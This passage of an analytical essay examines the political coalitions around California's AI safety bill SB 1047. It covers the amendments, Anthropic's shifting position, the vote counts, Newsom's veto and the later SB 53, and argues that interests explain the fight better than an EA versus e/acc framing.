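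The politicians had interests too. Lovely reports that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capitalists, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. Brice, citing Politico, says Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat and might have to run against Pelosi's daughter. None of this proves a motive, and a member of Congress representing Silicon Valley would probably listen to its employers even without donations.

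The companies also used politicians' opposition to argue against the bill. According to *Lies and deception*, an article attacking a16z's campaign, OpenAI made few arguments of its own in its letter but cited Pelosi and the other representatives as a reason to veto the bill. Pelosi had in turn cited Fei-Fei Li.

### Researchers and open-source developers

Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", criticised the bill in Fortune on 6 August. She called SB 1047 "well-meaning" but said it would hurt universities, the public sector and small companies more than the technology giants. She argued that programmers would write and share less code if they feared that someone might delete the models they built on, and that students would have fewer models to study. The California Chamber of Commerce summarised her article for its members.

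This mostly misread the bill, given the limit on the shutdown duty. But a better version of Li's worry doesn't depend on a kill switch. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it can't recall them or stop other people from removing the safeguards. SB 1047 required the developer to take reasonable precautions against what modified copies might do, so a cautious company might decide not to publish its weights.

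Researchers at seven University of California campuses, joined by graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California, said in a joint statement that the bill would damage research by discouraging open releases. They also said the exemption for smaller models was insufficient, and called forecasting AI risks and assessing dangerous capabilities "unscientific".

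The point about the exemption is serious. No open model in 2024 was large enough for the bill to cover, but the frontier keeps advancing, and researchers who could study only exempt models would fall further behind it. In their June letter, the policy institutes therefore predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. But they also complained that computing costs fall so fast that a competitor could train an equal model six months later for less than $100 million and escape the law. If so, open models would trail the frontier by some months, which would hurt research, but much less than a phase-out would.

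The AI Alliance, an industry and academic group that IBM and Meta founded, said that the bill would make startups more dependent on proprietary systems. In a friendlier letter of 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported Wiener's goals and thanked his staff for listening, but wanted changes to protect open-source developers. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, also shared the bill's aim but faulted its design. Critics like him have no obvious place in a war between two movements, since they shared the supporters' aim but, like the opponents, objected to the text.

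### Liability for the model or for its use

Nearly all these opponents shared one objection, which was also their best. They said that SB 1047 put legal responsibility on whoever built a model, when it belonged with whoever misused it. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and AI investor, argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. The August letter to Newsom likewise objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, which went to legislators before the Assembly vote, compared the bill to requiring the maker of a powerful engine to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous vehicle with it, and to pay if someone did.

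The comparison exaggerates what the bill asked for. The earlier version required "reasonable assurance" and explicitly stated that this did not mean certainty. The final version required reasonable care, and engine makers already owe the public a similar duty.

Wiener replied that developers already faced liability. Under existing tort law, anyone harmed by a model can sue its developer, whatever the model cost. He said SB 1047 was narrower because only the Attorney General could sue under it. He also said the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe, but this was an overstatement, since the bill also allowed court orders over an imminent threat. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts between developers and users often block ordinary negligence claims for financial loss, so the bill did add to developers' liability. That seems right, but the argument covers only financial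 loss, not deaths or injuries from a cyberattack.

Supporters can also argue that punishing the user works badly for harms on this scale. Someone planning to release a pathogen already faces life in prison and is unlikely to worry about a lawsuit, and no individual could pay for $500 million of damage. The developer, however, can test the model before releasing it.

The disagreement, then, is about whether such tests are good enough for the law to rely on. Two trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), told Newsom that standards for measuring these risks did not yet exist. The academics had said much the same, though they had no compliance costs to avoid. This was a fair description of the field in 2024. It is harder to accept from the companies, because the Chamber also boasted in its alert that many of its members had signed the White House commitments, which included safety testing, and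 those promises meant little if testing was too immature to require.

### Interest or ideology

Lovely rejects both the e/acc story and the EA one. In his account, "AI's capitalists" were defending what they saw as their material interests against civil society groups, workers and the public. His best evidence is that a16z said it spoke for "little tech" while holding investments in OpenAI and Facebook. He also points out that the firm had recently backed Li's billion-dollar startup, a fact Fortune left out when it published her article.

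Li may well have believed everything she wrote, since she had worked at a university for years and had her own reasons to care about academic research. But readers should have known about the investment, which makes her a poor example of a disinterested critic. Ng also invested in AI companies, and Hugging Face's business depended on open models.

The remaining critics had much less to gain. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group, and most of the graduate students who signed the university statement presumably had no venture capital behind them. They might have been wrong about the bill, but money does not explain why they opposed it. The bill's supporters were also more mixed than Lovely suggests. About half of those registered were companies, and the public took part mainly by responding to polls.

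Commercial interest still explains more of the opposition than e/acc does. It accounts for Google, Meta, OpenAI and the technology trade groups, which had reason to oppose liability with or without e/acc. It explains less well why fuel retailers and barrier suppliers opposed the bill, since they were never going to train a $100 million model. They were probably following the Chamber of Commerce, or opposing new liability for business on principle.

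a16z's financial and ideological reasons for fighting the bill are almost impossible to separate. The firm managed funds with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen had called slowing AI a form of murder. In its letter to Wiener, the firm argued only from costs, law and competition, but a lawyer would have written the letter that way whatever Andreessen believed.

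## Who changed position and who decided

Several people and companies took positions on SB 1047 that don't fit the proxy-war framing, and some of them changed position when Wiener amended the bill. Governor Newsom, who decided the outcome, belonged to neither movement. Most explanations of his veto involve wealthy Democratic donors and well-connected lobbyists, though nobody has shown that they changed his mind.

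### Anthropic and the August amendments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the AI company people most often link to EA, and Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors. It held back from supporting the bill at first, and in the summer it offered its support only if Wiener amended the text. One of its main objections was that the state could act against a developer before any harm had happened. If loyalty to the movement decided who backed the bill, Anthropic should have supported it from the start.

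Wiener announced a large set of amendments on 15 August, the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11–3. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed them all. These were the main ones:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No division; an existing state agency takes over its main tasks |
| Statements of compliance | Penalty of perjury for false ones | No perjury penalty |
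| Duty to prevent critical harm | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law |
| Civil penalties | Possible even without harm | Only for actual harm or an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuned models | No minimum cost | $10 million minimum |
| Prices | Uniform price lists for developers and cloud companies | No such duty |

A few changes made the bill stricter. The state would now write binding rules for auditors and could seek penalties from any who knowingly misled it. Developers had to publish redacted safety protocols instead of sending the protocols to the division, as the earlier draft required. The exception for publicly available information became narrower and no longer covered, for instance, a bioweapon recipe that only an expert could piece together from obscure virology papers.

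Most of the amendments, though, made concessions to critics, and some removed provisions the bill's own sponsors wanted. Economic Security California Action had demanded the price lists, but remained a co-sponsor after they were dropped. One supporter told CalMatters (2024) that losing the Frontier Model Division weakened the bill, but still wanted the bill to pass.

The following week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and the version Anthropic had proposed. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he was not certain. He liked the duty to publish safety plans and be honest about them, and he expected the threat of liability to deter carelessness. He still disliked the rules on court orders and the requirement that cloud companies identify their customers. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the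 letter was not an endorsement.

Anthropic's position therefore changed with the bill's text, which suggests that the provisions mattered. The company had commercial reasons to want a weaker bill, since it would have had to comply with it. But Google, Meta and OpenAI faced similar costs and got the same amendments, and they stayed opposed. Beliefs about risk probably explain part of the difference. Amodei told Newsom that serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years, and a company that expects that has more reason to accept a safety law. Many effective altruists shared this belief, but Anthropic could hold it without taking instructions from the movement.

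Other critics changed their positions less. The eight California Democrats in Congress conceded that the bill had improved but still opposed it. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, had feared that it would slow progress towards human-level AI, but he stopped objecting because he came to think it would do almost nothing. OpenAI wrote its letter of opposition after the amendments and named no provision it wanted changed. It called for regulation to be left to Congress, but in the same month it backed another California bill, AB 3211, on labelling AI-generated content.

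Andreessen Horowitz had complained about the perjury clause and the lack of a minimum cost for fine-tuned models. Amendments resolved both complaints, but the firm still opposed the bill. This lends some support to Hendrycks's charge that venture capitalists would oppose the bill whatever it contained. However, the amendments kept developers' liability, which was the opponents' main objection, so the firm could keep opposing the bill without contradicting itself.

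The reaction to Anthropic's letter is better evidence of tribal loyalty. One opponent called for a boycott of the company. Garry Tan warned that its customers would notice how "decelerationist" it was. Brian Chau, who also opposed the bill, said such hostility made him uncomfortable and warned of a purity spiral. Startup founders who depended on the same investors and customers had a reason to keep quiet if they disagreed, so the opposition in Silicon Valley may have looked more united than it was.

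### Enthusiasts who backed the bill

Elon Musk came out for SB 1047 on 26 August, calling it "a tough call" and writing that California "should probably pass" it. His company xAI was building large models and would have faced the same duties as its rivals. Astral Codex Ten welcomed him as the ideal ally because nobody could mistake him for one of the nanny-state Democrats who, according to opponents, were using the bill to try to crush progress.

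Musk's support for SB 1047 complicates the proxy-war account but does not refute it. He had warned about AI for many years, and Hendrycks advised xAI, so his support was less surprising than it looked. Martin Casado of a16z suspected a trick, since Musk had left California and was now backing a law that Casado thought would hurt the state. Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc founder, suspected the same, but xAI was still in California.

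Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is harder to place in either camp. He backed the bill, and he had given the Future of Life Institute the cryptocurrency that made it rich. That was the largest single gift in Weiss-Blatt's total for EA spending on AI risk. Yet he calls himself a techno-optimist, and in 2023 he proposed his own variant of accelerationism, "d/acc", which would speed up technologies that favour defence over attack.

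Some less famous accelerationists also backed the bill. Aidan McLau, founder of the startup Topology AI, described himself as an accelerationist and a libertarian and said he was "coming out of the closet" as a supporter. He compared the bill to seat belts and driving licences, which made it unnecessary to ban cars. Another founder, Justin Harvey, wrote that he hated regulation and wanted AI to go fast, but thought the bill was a reasonable first step. E/acc has no membership roll, so how people describe themselves is about the best evidence of who belongs to it. Two founders are a tiny sample, though, and McLau's phrase "coming out of the closet" suggests that he expected his friends to object.

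The companies were also divided internally. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece against the veto, says that employees of leading AI companies told the governor the requirements were "feasible and appropriate". Dean Ball, who had done more than most to portray the bill as an EA project, was struck that "Nancy Pelosi and e/acc" were on one side and Musk and Wiener on the other. He said he liked this about AI policy.

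### The votes and the polls

Published accounts differ on the Assembly vote of 28 August. Fortune (2024) reported 41–9, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49–15, and the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), has 48–16. The first two figures were probably early counts, since members can add or change votes after the roll call and the journal notes several such changes on other bills that day. For the Senate's final vote the next day, Wiener's office gave 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, while the legislative history on FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page has 30–9.

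Wiener's office called both votes bipartisan. In the Assembly, support was barely so, with 46 Democrats and two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voting for the bill. The opponents were more mixed, with nine Republicans and seven Democrats. Another 15 members did not vote. Robert Rivas, the speaker, voted for the bill despite the letter to him from the eight Democrats in Congress.

Opposition to SB 1047 in the legislature grew late. By the end of June, four committees had passed the bill with no votes against it, and only one senator had voted no on the floor. After that, the Assembly Judiciary Committee passed it 9–1 and the Appropriations Committee 11–3, and 16 Assembly members and nine senators voted against it on the floor. This happened in the same weeks that Wiener was weakening the bill, which suggests that the public campaign influenced some legislators, though far too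 few to stop the bill.

The two sides also argued over whether the public supported the bill. Opponents released a poll with a loaded question, which Astral Codex Ten parodied as asking whether people supported a horrible bill that would devastate innovation. Supporters and opponents then agreed on a fair wording, and in a poll using it, Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 per cent. Democrats, Republicans, young people, old people and technology workers all supported it strongly.

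The jointly worded poll is the best of the three. Gandhi's figure of 82 per cent was for the bill's core provisions, and the 20-point gap is a fair measure of how much the answers depend on the question. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047 before the pollster described it, so even the best poll mainly records what people think of a short summary. But it still shows how few people the quarrel involved. Republican voters and technology workers liked the idea, although most Republicans who voted in the Assembly opposed it and technology employers' trade associations were lobbying against it.

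### The veto

The legislature sent the bill to Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on the 29th, a day before his deadline. Legislators could have overridden him with two thirds of each house. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, which would have been enough, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short.

Newsom gave two main reasons. The first was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The second was a lack of evidence. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill that followed, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes him as agreeing with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI's capabilities were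 heading.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener summarised the governor as objecting that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He added that he would have welcomed this advice while there was still time to change the text.

Alexander was ruder, and doubted that anyone in the world wanted to reject SB 1047 for being too soft on small models. Opponents had spent months demanding guarantees that the bill would never touch small developers, and supporters had gladly agreed.

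Newsom had borrowed an objection from people who would have strongly opposed his solution to it. The free-market institutes had complained in June that cheaper models would soon escape the law, but they wanted less regulation. A commentator named Witold Wnuk had argued that such a weak bill would give AI companies moral cover, but he was criticizing the bill's weakness in general.

One of Alexander's anonymous sources read Newsom more charitably, as meaning that the state should regulate the uses of AI instead of the models. For example, if a company fine-tuned a general model to do paralegal work, that company would bear most of the responsibility for safety, rather than the original developer. This is close to what Andrew Ng and a16z had asked for. Alexander replied that this approach works for paralegal services but not for terrorism, because al-Qaeda will not comply with Californian regulations.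 On this reading, Newsom did at least agree with the bill's opponents, but his position had the same weakness as theirs.

Because the stated reasons seemed so weak, supporters looked for others and pointed to Ron Conway, an investor and major Democratic donor. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and organised technology companies against the recall. Transformer adds that Conway owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, a French AI company, and that a16z had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist.

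Other people can check those claims about money, jobs and shareholdings. The evidence for what happened next is weaker. Transformer writes that Conway "reportedly lobbied hard" against the bill, and Alexander writes that he "apparently" did. The claim that Newsom vetoed it to repay Conway, or to keep donors happy before a run for president, is an inference, since neither writer cites a conversation, a document or a witness from the governor's office. The case against Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, is weaker still. Alexander names him and Tan as influential opponents and guesses that "something vaguely similar probably applies" to them.

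Conway's motive is also unclear. Alexander says he doesn't fully understand it, since Conway's AI investments were no larger than many other people's. One of Conway's investments was in Anthropic, which had decided that the bill was probably worth having.

The inference is still plausible. Governors listen to people who helped them keep their jobs, and Newsom may have believed his stated reasons while also noticing whom a veto would please. If the inference is entirely correct, a few rich Democrats with long-standing ties to the governor killed SB 1047, and effective accelerationism had little to do with it. The closest link to that movement is a16z, because of Andreessen's sympathies, but even a16z approached Newsom conventionally, by hiring someone he knew. Alexander, who supported the bill, thought the firm was the loudest opponent but perhaps not the most influential. In his view, the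 winners had been building political influence for decades, while his own side had hardly existed that long.

### What Newsom did next

On the day he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise him on AI, with Fei-Fei Li listed first. Alexander compared this to O. J. Simpson's promise to find the real killer. The comparison looks wrong in hindsight, because the group published its final report in June 2025, Wiener used its recommendations in a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it that September.

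SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 in July 2025, a large developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, but the state would set no minimum standard for the protocol. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, while SB 53 would let a developer release one and explain why. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious incident, rather than the 72 hours in SB 1047. SB 53 also dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and the committee proposed only that they disclose whether they could.

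SB 53 helps test the reasons Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047. His demand for evidence holds up fairly well, since he commissioned a study and signed a bill based on it. His worry about small models does not, because if he had really rejected SB 1047 for ignoring them, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. The July text of SB 53 applied only to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as in SB 1047, and the committee wanted to exempt any with less than $100 million in annual revenue. If smaller developers turned out to be dangerous, the Attorney General could report this to the legislature but could not regulate them without a new law.

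The coalitions changed less than the text did. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills. On the second, Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund, the co-sponsor with the clearest EA funding. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, was among the supporters.

On the other side, the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 as it had opposed SB 1047, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group joined it. But the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies among the technology trade associations, which had fought SB 1047 outright, said they would drop their opposition to SB 53 in return for amendments. The Senate had already passed an earlier version 37–0. If the two movements would have fought over any bill of this kind, they should have fought again over SB 53, but the business groups, at least, cared about the bill's contents.

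In September 2026, NPR published a guide that describes many factions in the AI debate instead of two. It describes the debate two years after the veto, so it can't prove that there were as many factions in 2024, but it fits the mix of people who fought over SB 1047 better than the idea of a war between two movements does.

In the same month, Newsom ordered state agencies to work on kill switches and mandatory outside verification, both of which he had rejected when he vetoed SB 1047.
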